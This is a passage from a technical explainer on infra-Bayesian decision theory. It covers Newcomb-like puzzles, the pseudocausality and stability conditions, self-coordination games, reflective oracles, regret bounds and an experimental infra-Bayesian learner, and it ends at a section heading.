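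The noise can also come from the agent. Appel considers an agent that knows which action it intends, but sometimes experiments by doing the opposite, depending on a coin toss. The predictor foresees the result of the toss but has to guess the intention. Suppose it wrongly believes that the agent intends to take both boxes whatever it sees. When the coin calls for an experiment, the predictor expects the agent to one-box, so it fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box, contrary to the predictor's belief, but the coin makes it take both boxes.

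Experiments can help an ordinary learner too. Suppose the simple learner from the repeated Newcomb's problem starts with all its estimates at $0 and takes both boxes at first. The first time it would try one-boxing if box B were full, the predictor foresees this and fills the box. The learner gets $1,000,000 and keeps one-boxing. It never takes both boxes when box B is full, because the predictor leaves the box empty whenever the learner would do so. But for the same reason, a learner that starts with an estimate of $2,000,000 for taking both boxes when box B is full will never correct that estimate.

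### Pseudocausal and stable problems

Kosoy gives two conditions that separate the full-box version from puzzles the theory can handle. An outcome is a full record of what the agent saw and did, and it is compatible with a policy if the policy prescribes every action in it. Let ν_π be the probabilities of the possible outcomes when the agent follows policy π and the predictor knows it.

A problem is pseudocausal if, for any two policies π and π′,

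if every outcome with positive probability under ν_π is compatible with π′, then ν_π = ν_π′.

Two policies must lead to the same results if they differ only in situations that have probability zero under one of them.

A problem is stable if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

if every outcome with positive probability under ν_π is compatible with π*, then π is optimal too.

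Here the results may differ, as long as no bad policy looks just like π* in every situation that the bad policy reaches.

Every pseudocausal problem is stable. If all the outcomes of a policy are compatible with an optimal policy π*, pseudocausality implies that the two policies lead to the same results, so the first policy is also optimal. Kosoy once states the implication the other way round, but she also classifies the empty-box version as stable and not pseudocausal, which contradicts the reversed implication. Gelb uses "pseudocausality" for the condition that Kosoy calls stability, so the two can classify the same problem differently just because their definitions differ.

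| Problem | Pseudocausal | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Yes | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | No | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | No | No |
| Transparent boxes, noisy version | Yes | Yes |

In the empty-box version, an agent that one-boxes only if box B is empty always sees a full box and takes both. An agent that always two-boxes would do the same with a full box, but it gets an empty one, so the problem isn't pseudocausal. The problem is stable because the second agent takes both boxes when box B is empty, which the best policy would never do.

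In the full-box version, an agent that always two-boxes sees that box B is empty and takes both boxes. An agent with the optimal policy of one-boxing only if box B is full would do the same on seeing it empty. Similarly, an agent that one-boxes only if box B is empty sees it empty and takes only that box, as would an agent with the other optimal policy, always one-boxing. The problem isn't stable, because in each case a suboptimal policy leads to the same action as an optimal one. With noise, the agents with suboptimal policies sometimes see a full box and take both, which an agent with either optimal policy would not do.

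### The convergence theorem

Gelb proves that the model leads to the right policy in every stable problem, provided the agent is patient and faces the problem repeatedly. Let D_γ(π) be the true expected loss of policy π with discount factor γ, and let W_γ(π) be its worst-case loss under the model. Both are averages per round that give later rounds less weight. If the problem is stable, then

min_π W_γ(π) − min_π D_γ(π) → 0 as γ → 1.

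The second part of the theorem is that if a family of policies comes arbitrarily close to the lowest worst-case loss as γ approaches 1, it also comes arbitrarily close to the lowest true loss. This follows from the first part because the correct forecast is always one of the forecasts the model allows, so a policy's true loss can't exceed its worst-case loss.

The proof of the first part resembles the calculation with ε = 0.01. Suppose that in every round the agent follows π*, the optimal policy from the definition of stability, and let L* be its true loss. Consider a forecast that would give the agent a loss greater than L* in some round. If the agent had no chance of contradicting it, the agent would see and do the same things as an agent with some worse policy, which stability rules out. So the agent has some chance of contradicting each such forecast. Since there are finitely many forecasts,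 the probability that the agent doesn't contradict a given one of these is at most some q < 1, with the same q for all of them.

If the predictor makes m forecasts that hurt the agent, the worst-case loss is at most q^m, because at most that much probability remains after them. The loss is also at most L* + (1 − γ^m), because m bad rounds matter little to a patient agent. As γ approaches 1, the second bound is close to L* when m is small, and the first is close to zero when m is large. The proof works in the noisy example, where q is 0.99, but fails in the full-box version with a perfect predictor, where q would have to be 1.

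Kosoy also states that, for every stable problem, DDT and FDT agree beyond some finite number of repetitions. She doesn't think the need for repetition is a serious drawback, since a learner needs some repetition anyway. She adds that problems close to being unstable need more of it.

### Kosoy's defence of the condition

Kosoy considers it natural to exclude problems in which the outcome depends on situations of probability zero. A real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces. If it observes something its model ruled out, it should conclude that the model was wrong and that it faces a different problem. Suppose an agent that always two-boxes believes the predictor is perfect. If it ever saw a full box, it would have to give up this belief, and would then have no reason to leave $1,000 behind.

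When a reader objected that learning agents should solve such problems despite the difficulty, Kosoy replied that one could probably prove an impossibility theorem.

The argument explains why an agent that has settled on two-boxing continues to do it, but it is a weaker defence of settling on two-boxing in the first place. A full box has probability zero only if the agent's policy is to take both boxes when it sees one, and the agent is still choosing its policy. An agent that one-boxes when it sees a full box will see one in every round, as it should if the predictor is perfect, so it has no reason to doubt its model.

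A better point in Kosoy's favour is that real predictors make mistakes, so the noisy version is more realistic. But how much this helps depends on how long the agent plays. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake once in a million times, and the game lasts 1,000 rounds. One-boxing a full box then guarantees only about $2,000 a round. If the agent can instead take $5,000 a round to skip the boxes, it will, and will miss out on $995,000 a round. The problem is pseudocausal and the theorem applies to it, but 1,000 rounds are too few for the agent to benefit.

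### Infinite rewards and tiny probabilities

With an infinite reward for contradictions, the agent no longer needs repetition in the noisy version. The worst case is then a correct forecast, as with the host and the wallet, so one-boxing a full box guarantees $1,000,000 even in a single round, for any ε above zero. When ε is zero, there is no chance of a contradiction and the guarantee falls to $1,000, so infinite reward alone does not solve the full-box version.

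In 2020, Appel and Kosoy allowed a model to mark an outcome as possible even if its probability is zero, as if it had an infinitely small chance of happening. Under a false forecast, the agent could then still see a full box and refute the forecast. The worst case is again a correct forecast, so the agent one-boxes.

They also offer a way to avoid contradictions altogether. In the most general form of their theory, they can list the results of each policy directly, without deriving them from a set of environments. For the full-box version, the list would assign $1,000,000 to agents that one-box a full box.

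Kosoy uses the name "idealised DDT" for the rule that results when the constant added to every loss grows without limit. It is related to the first of these ideas. In the noisy version with ε = 0.01, suppose K dollars are subtracted from every real outcome. In a single round, an agent that would one-box only if box B is full falls short of $1,001,000 by K + $1,000 if the predictor judges it correctly, and by 0.99 × (K + $1,000,000) on average if the predictor expects it always to two-box. Once K exceeds $98.9 million, the correct prediction leaves the agent with the larger average shortfall. A smaller ε requires a larger K, but as K grows without limit, this happens for every positive ε.

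In every stable problem, any policy that is optimal under idealised DDT is also optimal under FDT, even without repetition. But idealised DDT has the same kind of jump here as in the host example, which is why Kosoy thinks it is incompatible with learning. One-boxing a full box guarantees $1,000,000 if ε is one in a billion, but only $1,000 if ε is zero. Under ordinary DDT, over 1,000 rounds, increasing ε from zero to one in a billion raises the guarantee only from $1,000 to about $1,001.

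Marking outcomes of probability zero as possible removes the jump at ε = 0 but creates another. A model that marks a full box as possible and a model that doesn't may assign the same probability to every observation. No amount of data could then distinguish them, but their optimal policies differ. The designer would have to decide in advance which model the agent should believe.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

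Kosoy and Appel have also developed a variant called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from a bird's-eye view instead of from the agent's point of view. The agent knows its own source code and searches the universe for places where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

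Kosoy initially applied the same condition to physicalist agents, then withdrew this after her husband Marcus pointed out the mistake. She now says that pseudocausality isn't quite the right test of fairness for them, and that a physicalist agent would one-box in a simple repeated version of the full-box problem. A likely reason is that a predictor that simulates the agent's response to a full box runs the agent's code on that input. The simulation is therefore part of the universe the hypothesis describes, even if no real full box ever appears. If Kosoy is right, any impossibility theorem would have to allow for learners of this kind.

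Physicalist agents may still depart from updateless decision theory in more complicated puzzles. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either button, and the agent is not allowed to randomize. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might not, because it may regard a version of itself that pressed the button it never intended to press as somebody else, whose choices it can't predict.

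In her other example, the agent sees a red or a green light before it presses button A or B. The predictor fills the box if the agent would one-box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B, but the light is always red. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green, so it finds a full box after red and takes both boxes. A physicalist agent might plan to two-box after green as well, since remembering a green light would convince it that its assumptions about the world were wrong. The predictor would then leave its box empty.

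## Choosing alongside a predicted copy of oneself

In 2025 Kosoy described two puzzles in which an agent has to coordinate with the choice it would have made if a fair coin had landed the other way. In both, the agent sees how the coin landed, and a predictor knows what the agent would have chosen in the other case.

### Self-coordination

The agent sees the result of a coin flip, then presses one of three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects that the agent would have pressed the same button if the coin had landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always presses A or always presses B therefore gets $4 every time, while an agent that presses A after heads and B after tails gets nothing.

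FDT recommends always pressing A or always pressing B. The recommendations of CDT and EDT depend on what the agent believes about itself. Suppose the coin has landed heads, and the agent regards its choice after tails as independent of its current choice. If it thinks it would press A after tails with probability q, it expects 4q dollars from pressing A now, which is more than $3 only if q is above 75%. An agent that has no idea what it would do gives each button a probability of one third, expects $1.33 from either A or B, and presses C.

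It presses C after tails for the same reason. Over the rounds, the agent becomes almost certain that it would press C in the other case too, and the payoff it expects from A falls towards zero. Kosoy calls this an equilibrium. The agent's belief about itself is accurate, but it keeps the agent earning $3 a round. If the agent had started 80% sure that it would press A after either result, it would have pressed A and earned $4.

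An ordinary learner can get stuck in the same way. Suppose it presses C nine times out of ten and otherwise tries A or B, choosing independently after each coin result. Pressing A then pays $4 only if the learner would also have pressed A after the other result, which has a 5% chance. A therefore pays 20 cents on average, so C looks much better.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simpler case in which an agent loses money by reasoning about itself. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, and takes the $10 if it finds none. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true. The second half would be true because the agent did not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition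 is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

### Repetition frees the incomplete-model agent

An agent with an incomplete model assigns no probabilities to its own policies, so it lacks the beliefs about itself that trap the other agents. Its model contains one environment for each of the nine policies the predictor might expect. If the agent contradicts the policy expected in an environment, the model counts the outcome as the best possible payoff, $4.

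In a single round, this agent presses C as well. Suppose it would always press A, but the predictor expects A after heads and B after tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the predictor is wrong and pressing A counts as $4. The average is $2, less than the $3 from button C.

A contradiction in any round counts as if the agent had earned $4 in every round. If the predictor makes m mistakes of this kind, the agent loses 4m dollars, but only if the coin hides every mistake, which has probability 1/2^m. The average total loss is therefore 4m/2^m dollars, which is never more than $2, however long the game lasts.

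| Rounds | Guarantee per round, always A | Guarantee per round, always C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 3 | $3.33 | $3.00 |
| 10 | $3.80 | $3.00 |
| 100 | $3.98 | $3.00 |

From the third round on, always pressing A has the better guarantee. Repetition doesn't help the CDT agent, because it only strengthens the agent's true belief that it would press C.

### The self-prisoner's dilemma

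In the other puzzle, the agent cooperates or defects after seeing the coin, and it plays against the choice it would have made after the other result. Kosoy uses the usual prisoner's dilemma structure. The amounts below come from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which uses them for the ordinary two-player game.

| | Predicted choice: cooperate | Predicted choice: defect |
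|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $2 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $3 | $1 |

Always cooperating earns $2 a round and always defecting earns $1. Cooperating after only one of the coin results earns $0 half the time and $3 the other half, an average of $1.50. FDT therefore recommends always cooperating.

CDT recommends defecting, since defecting pays $1 more whichever choice the predictor expects. EDT as usually defined also recommends defecting, but only if the agent regards its choices after heads and tails as independent, whereas Kosoy writes that EDT defects whatever the agent believes about itself. If the agent is sure that it will make the same choice after both results, but not yet sure which, its cooperation is evidence that the predictor expects cooperation, so it expects $2 from cooperating and $1 from defecting. In self-coordination, the same belief would lead it to press A or B.

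A CDT agent may also cooperate if it is unsure whether it is real or simulated. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the observation that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be in a simulation run by the predictor, in which case one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box. The same idea applies here if the predictor simulates the agent's response to the other coin result and the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. A real agent loses $1 by cooperating, while a simulated agent that cooperates gains $2 for the real one, whatever the real one does. CDT therefore recommends cooperating if the chance of being in the simulation is above one third.

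In self-coordination, an agent that is unsure whether it is real or simulated still has no reason to press A if it is convinced it would press C in the other case. Pressing A earns nothing if the agent is real, and changes nothing if it is simulated, because the real agent presses C and gets $3 anyway.

An agent with an incomplete model cooperates when there are at least two rounds. In a single round, always cooperating guarantees only $1.50, because the predictor may wrongly expect the agent to defect after one of the coin results. This ties with cooperating after only one result, which guarantees the same amount. Over two or more rounds, the chance of a contradiction makes a wrong prediction no worse for the agent than a correct one. Always cooperating then guarantees the full $2 a round, and no other policy guarantees more. Both puzzles are pseudocausal, since the agent faces each coin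 result half the time.

### When the other player is a separate learner

Kosoy's other test from 2018 was interaction between several agents, for which she had an answer only in zero-sum games. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins $1 from the other if the coins match and loses $1 if they don't. A player whose model allows the opponent to do anything can guarantee an average of $0 by choosing at random, provided the opponent can't foresee the result. If both players do this, neither can average more than $0 by switching strategies, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

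Outside zero-sum games, the amount one player can guarantee itself no longer limits what the other can earn. When two learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the amounts above, and each learner's model allows the other to do anything, a learner can guarantee itself $1 a round by defecting, while cooperating guarantees nothing. It therefore has low regret under this model if it averages at least $1 a round. Two learners meet this standard whether they both always defect or both always cooperate.

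A learner could also have the model "if I keep cooperating, the other player will cooperate", which guarantees $2. If both learners start with the highest guarantee on their lists, they may both try cooperating and continue. But if one defects in the early rounds, the other rejects this model as false and falls back on defecting for a guaranteed $1. If the first learner was about to try cooperating, it now finds that its opponent defects. The outcome depends on the learners' lists of hypotheses and on who tries what first.

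An agent that cooperates in the self-prisoner's dilemma may still fail to cooperate with another learner. In the self-prisoner's dilemma, the predicted choice is the agent's own, so if the agent always cooperates, a forecast that it will defect is false, and the agent's choices eventually contradict that forecast. A separate learner can defect against a cooperator, which contradicts only the cooperator's optimistic expectation. The other learner has its own rewards and hypotheses, and responds to the agent's policy only through what it observes. Even two identical programs can come to behave differently if they receive different observations.

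Incomplete models can provide a weaker guarantee in general games. For each of many simple policies, an agent can have the model "this policy earns at least a certain amount". If the agent can learn these models, it eventually does at least as well as the simple policies. A more complicated policy might still do better, so the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy's 2025 results for predicted choices don't guarantee one in general games either.

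### Reflective oracles

Another approach is to give each agent hypotheses that describe the other exactly. Meulemans and colleagues review a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about Bayesian agents in a repeated game who see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. If each agent gives some weight to the other's actual strategy, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

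The condition, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy. Suppose each agent has a list of policies the other might follow, and computes its best response. If the first agent's best response isn't on the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs, so its best response may change to a policy that isn't on the first agent's list. Adding that policy can then change the first agent's best response. A solution needs a pair of lists in which each already contains the best response computed from the other.

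A reflective oracle makes this possible. It answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with a probability greater than q?", where T may itself consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random. This prevents a paradox when a program asks whether it outputs 1 more than half the time and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so either answer is allowed. Randomness plays the same role in Death in Damascus, where tossing a coin is the only ratifiable policy.

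Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some of them are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers. An agent like AIXI with access to such an oracle can have hypotheses about worlds that contain other agents like itself, so it can satisfy the grain of truth condition. Kosoy objected that this approach assumes all the agents use the same oracle.

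The resulting equilibrium need not be cooperative. If two agents use the oracle to predict each other in a single prisoner's dilemma, and each takes the best action given that prediction, both defect even if their programs are identical. In the repeated game, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to defect forever, but also for each to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Against an opponent using the second strategy, a defection gains $1 now and loses $1 in every later round, so cooperating is better if the discount factor is above one half. A theorem about convergence to Nash equilibria doesn't determine which of these equilibria the agents reach.

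Outside repeated games with known payoffs, even the Nash result can fail. An agent may believe that any departure from its current policy would lead to disaster, so it never departs and never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. Meulemans and colleagues therefore describe the general result as a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given beliefs that its own experience doesn't contradict.

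### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues propose agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, and update on both. An agent's choice can therefore be evidence about another player who resembles it, as in EDT.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. If it knows this, it expects $2 from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the copy is imperfect, let r be the probability that it makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating pays 2r dollars on average and defecting pays r + 3(1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r is above 75%.

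Training on such games may not teach a learner to reason this way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports a shift towards CDT in a language model. In its version of the game, a player who cooperates loses one point and its copy gains two. If the training samples the copies' moves separately and rewards each copy for its own score, one would expect a shift towards defecting, since defecting scores one point more under every policy.

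The theory of embedded agents again requires a grain of truth: the agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, with the agent in it. The paper meets this requirement with reflective oracles or with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. This is a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, so the theory also relies on a shared device. The agent must also give every possible history a positive probability, because otherwise it couldn't work out what follows from an action it is certain not to take.

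Under these assumptions, the agents in a repeated game approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best response to its beliefs about the universe, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with the other agents' actions, and its predictions are close to what actually happens. Under additional conditions, they approach an "embedded equilibrium", in which each policy is also the best response given how similar the agents actually are.

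Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect some similarity, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that a prior favouring short descriptions always contains some correlation between the agent and its environment. But some correlation may not be enough for cooperation. Suppose that after many rounds of mutual defection, an agent thinks there is a 98% chance that both will defect again, a 0.5% chance that both will cooperate, and a 1.5% chance that it will cooperate alone. Then the probability that the other player cooperates, given that the agent does, is only 25%. The agent therefore expects 50 cents from cooperating and $1 from defecting, so it keeps defecting and never finds out whether the other player would have cooperated too.

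## Learning guarantees, an implementation and the objections

The earlier calculations gave the best policy for an agent that already has the right hypothesis. A learner starts with many hypotheses and may need an impractical number of rounds to learn which ones to act on. The definition of learnability doesn't rule this out, because it only requires average regret to go to zero eventually. A regret bound is more informative because it limits the total regret after a given number of rounds.

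If the total after T rounds is at most √T dollars, the average is at most one cent a round after 10,000 rounds. If the total is at most T^(2/3) dollars, guaranteeing the same average takes a million rounds. Published bounds also include constants and logarithmic factors, which can make the wait much longer.

### Bounds for one choice per round

In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved a bound for agents that make one choice per round under "linear" incomplete models. For example, a taxi driver picks a district each evening. Half-hour trips pay $10 and one-hour trips pay $15. One hypothesis might be that trips near the harbour fill six hours an evening on average, in any mix of short and long. The worst mix is six long trips, so under this hypothesis the driver earns at least $90 an evening on average. The hypothesis is linear because the average numbers of trips satisfy the equation 0.5 × short +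 1 × long = 6. The driver has to learn the coefficients of such equations but doesn't have to predict the mix.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the thesis's bound as proportional to

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(W × T),

up to logarithmic factors. Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes. The number s is small when the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible outcomes, where a small error in a coefficient can change a lot. R measures how sensitive the problem is in other respects. Appel and Kosoy improve Z² to Z, as in the classical theory of linear bandits. Neither bound depends on the number of available actions.

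In this setting the adversary moves after the agent has chosen, so Newcomb's problem fits if the predictor foresees the act. With $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, one-boxing always pays $10 and two-boxing always pays $1. An ordinary bandit learner would learn this too, so the bound adds nothing here.

The puzzles in which the agent observes something before it chooses require a different description. Appel and Kosoy allow an "action" to be a whole policy for one round. In counterfactual mugging, the agent then chooses between "pay after heads", which earns $4,950 on average, and "refuse after heads", which earns nothing. It can learn the difference by trying both. This works even for the full-box version of the transparent-box puzzle, because a hypothesis can list what each policy earns without using contradictions.

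But a list doesn't help the agent generalise from one policy to another. If the payoffs of N policies are unrelated, the hypotheses need at least N dimensions. N doubles with each additional situation in which the agent has two options.

Using contradictions instead brings back another problem, because Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with T times the best guarantee for a single round. In self-coordination, that guarantee is $3, from pressing C. An agent could therefore press C forever and have no regret under that model, even though repetition would raise the guarantee for always pressing A towards $4.

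### Learning by running a prediction market

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm combines a forecaster with a rule for choosing actions. The forecaster works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market whenever its forecast falls outside the set of distributions that the hypothesis allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the forecasts keep violating a true hypothesis, its bettor profits reliably. This cannot continue when total wealth is fixed, so the forecasts must come close to satisfying every true hypothesis.

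This isn't enough to guarantee good choices. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees at least 70 cents from an action, the action pays 80 cents, and the market keeps forecasting 90. The forecast satisfies the hypothesis but is too optimistic. The market therefore includes a pessimist, who profits when rewards fall short of the forecasts.

To choose an action, the algorithm looks for a random mixture of actions that either earns nearly as much as the remaining hypotheses guarantee or produces evidence against them. The "decision-estimation coefficient" measures how much reward the agent must sacrifice in the worst case. If β limits the total forecasting error, the main term of the regret bound is

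2T × D(√(β/T)),

where D is the coefficient as a function of the average error per round. If D shrinks in proportion to that error, the term grows like √(βT). For a finite list of hypotheses, β grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. At a failure probability of 1%, it is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

The general theorem could apply to models that use contradictions, but Appel and Kosoy calculate rates only for linear bandits and for the setting below. They don't give a rate for learning Gelb's models of the puzzles.

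### Bounds for several choices per round

In many tasks, each round involves a series of choices and is called an episode. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent sees its current state, and each state and action has a set of possible distributions over the reward and next state, from which an adversary chooses. Equivalently, the agent plays a zero-sum game against an opponent whose actions it can't see. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, gave the first bound they knew of for such games.

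Tian and colleagues first ruled out the more ambitious goal of competing with the best fixed policy in hindsight. Their counterexample resembles a combination lock with one binary digit per step. The opponent scrambles what the learner sees along the way, so only the final reward shows whether the whole combination was right. With 30 steps there are more than a billion combinations, and no algorithm can do much better than guessing. They therefore compare the learner with the value it could guarantee against any opponent. Appel and Kosoy use the same comparison and cite this impossibility result as a reason.

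In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a stricter benchmark, which is what the learner could have guaranteed against the policies the opponent actually used. They describe their worst-case rate as the first of its kind, although Appel and Kosoy had already derived the same growth rate for the weaker benchmark when the total reward in an episode is limited.

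| Result | Setting | Growth of regret | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Linear, one choice per round | √T | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Linear, one choice per round | √T, with Z instead of Z² | Not shown |
| Appel and Kosoy | Several choices per episode | √T | No |
| Tian and colleagues | Several choices per episode | T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Several choices per episode, stricter benchmark | √T | No |

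Here T counts rounds or episodes, and the rates omit logarithmic factors.

These bounds still apply if the opponent is a predictor, but they may guarantee very little. In counterfactual mugging, the payment after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. The sets in a robust Markov decision process depend only on the current state and action, so the model has to allow any payment from $0 to $10,000 after tails. The best guarantee is then $0, which the agent gets by refusing, so a learner that refuses forever has no regret. Gelb's encoding avoids this by making the forecast part of a hidden state, but these bounds assume that the agent sees the state.

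Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor is the opponent and decides whether to fill the box. The learner can guarantee itself at most $1, by two-boxing, because the opponent might leave the box empty. Liu and colleagues let the opponent choose its policy after seeing the learner's, so their setting includes a predictor that knows the learner's probabilities.

Their stricter benchmark gives odd results with such a predictor. If the learner one-boxes in every episode, the box is always full. Against an opponent that always fills the box, two-boxing would guarantee $11, so the learner's regret is $1 per episode. But if the learner two-boxes with certainty in just one episode, the opponent's policies include leaving the box empty. The benchmark then falls to $1, and one-boxing beats it by $9 in each of the remaining episodes. Low regret in this sense therefore doesn't show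 whether a learner handles Newcomb's problem well.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes what its researchers call the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of the pairs (λμ, b) from the update rule for counterfactual mugging, where the constant b preserves the value of outcomes that observations have ruled out. The full set of pairs is infinite, but its corners are enough to calculate the worst case, just as a polygon's corners determine its shape. The update never creates new corners, so the agent can update the list directly. For slot machines, it also counts the plays and wins on each machine.

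If the agent has probabilities for its hypotheses, it averages them as a Bayesian would; otherwise it puts them in one set and considers the worst. It then calculates the worst-case value of each policy in a list of candidates, including randomised ones, draws an action from the best one, and updates its beliefs after the outcome. When given a single pair and the same starting probabilities as a Bayesian learner, the agent behaved identically to that learner in four slot-machine problems.

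For Newcomb's problem, they used the repeated game's payoffs of $10 or $0 for one-boxing and $11 or $1 for two-boxing. With a predictor of accuracy α, always one-boxing earns an average of 10α dollars and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10α dollars. The two are equal at the 55% threshold computed earlier, where every policy earns an average of $5.50. Randomizing between them never earns more on average than the better of the two, because the average payoff is linear in the probability of one-boxing.

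The agent chose the best policy at each accuracy the researchers tested, but it had nothing to learn because they gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy. Its beliefs did not change during the experiment. An ordinary expected-value maximiser with the same information and list of policies would also have succeeded. The experiment shows that the program can calculate a policy's value when the forecast depends on that policy, but not that the agent could discover this dependence or learn a model with contradictions.

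The researchers also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, including cases that require a randomised policy. They leave neural networks, large sets of hypotheses and problems with several decisions per round to future work.

### The price of caution

The most obvious objection to worst-case reasoning is that it makes an agent too cautious. The same researchers tested this with two slot machines. One has a 70% chance of winning $1 and the other has a 30% chance, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world there is no further danger, while in a risky world the better machine sometimes loses $1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which machine was better, but not to whether the world was risky.

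| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | $9.60 | $144.00 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 0.040 | $9.60 | $144.00 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.650 | $609.60 | $960.00 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | $39.60 | $40.00 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.015 | $0.40 | $4.80 |

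Regret here means the loss compared with the best policy for the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the badly mistaken Bayesian suffered, but did no better than a Bayesian with accurate expectations. When nearly all worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times that of the accurate Bayesian.

The figures fit runs of 100 plays, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays the trapped machine. In a safe world, the worse machine costs the agent 40 cents a play, so a regret of $39.60 means it chose that machine 99 times out of 100. In a risky world, the trapped machine costs an average of $9.60 a play compared with the other one. An agent that had to pick one machine for the whole run should therefore avoid the machine that might be trapped only if more than 4% of worlds are risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent avoids it whatever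 the percentage.

Appel and Kosoy's theory suggests the same remedy as in the casino: give the agent a second, more optimistic model. If the agent also had the hypothesis "the better machine earns 70 cents a play", it would eventually earn about that much in a safe world. The agent can therefore reason about the worst case within each model without staying pessimistic about the world.

However, testing the hopeful hypothesis can be expensive. In a risky world, an agent that kept playing the trapped machine until the first catastrophe would need 100 plays on average, at an expected cost of $960. In a safe world, the agent would need 2,400 plays to earn that much from the extra 40 cents per play. The test is therefore a poor investment in a run of 100 plays unless risky worlds are rare, but its cost is small over a run of a million. If the catastrophe destroyed the agent, it would have no later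 plays in which to recover the loss.

### Computing power and simpler learners

Another objection is that the agent may need too much computing power. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and neither is that of Liu and colleagues. A bound on the number of rounds is of little use if the agent takes too long to choose each action.

Kosoy and Pathak give a partial answer with an efficient algorithm that has regret of order √T for linear models in which the set of possible actions and the set of possible outcomes are each a ball. A simpler version plays the same action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. If the average is inconsistent with its current estimate of what the adversary can do, it widens the estimate and then chooses the action with the best worst case under the new one.

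They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless one exists for a large class of difficult problems. The special case therefore seems close to the limit of what is practical.

Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency requires total regret to grow no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1, with a constant that remains manageable as the problem gets larger. Without this requirement, a slow learner could look efficient by postponing its calculations until it had played so many rounds that the computing time seemed small in comparison. Its average regret would still go to zero, but extremely late.

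A critic might also ask why the agent needs incomplete models at all. Tian and colleagues' learner keeps only a table of estimated values and some weights for choosing actions, yet achieves a worst-case guarantee efficiently. In the original Newcomb's problem, an ordinary learner one-boxes if the predictor foresees its actions. A learner that treats whole policies as actions can handle counterfactual mugging.

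The last of these methods doesn't scale. Kosoy and Pathak point out that when a learner competes with the best policy in a finite class, its regret grows with the square root of the number of policies. An agent with two options in each of 20 situations has about a million policies, so, ignoring constants, it needs about ten billion rounds to reduce its average regret to 1% of the prize. An incomplete model could help by relating the policies, so that experience with one provides information about the others. That would be a clear advantage over simpler learners, but the published bounds don't yet establish it for the harder puzzles.

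### Bounded inductive rationality

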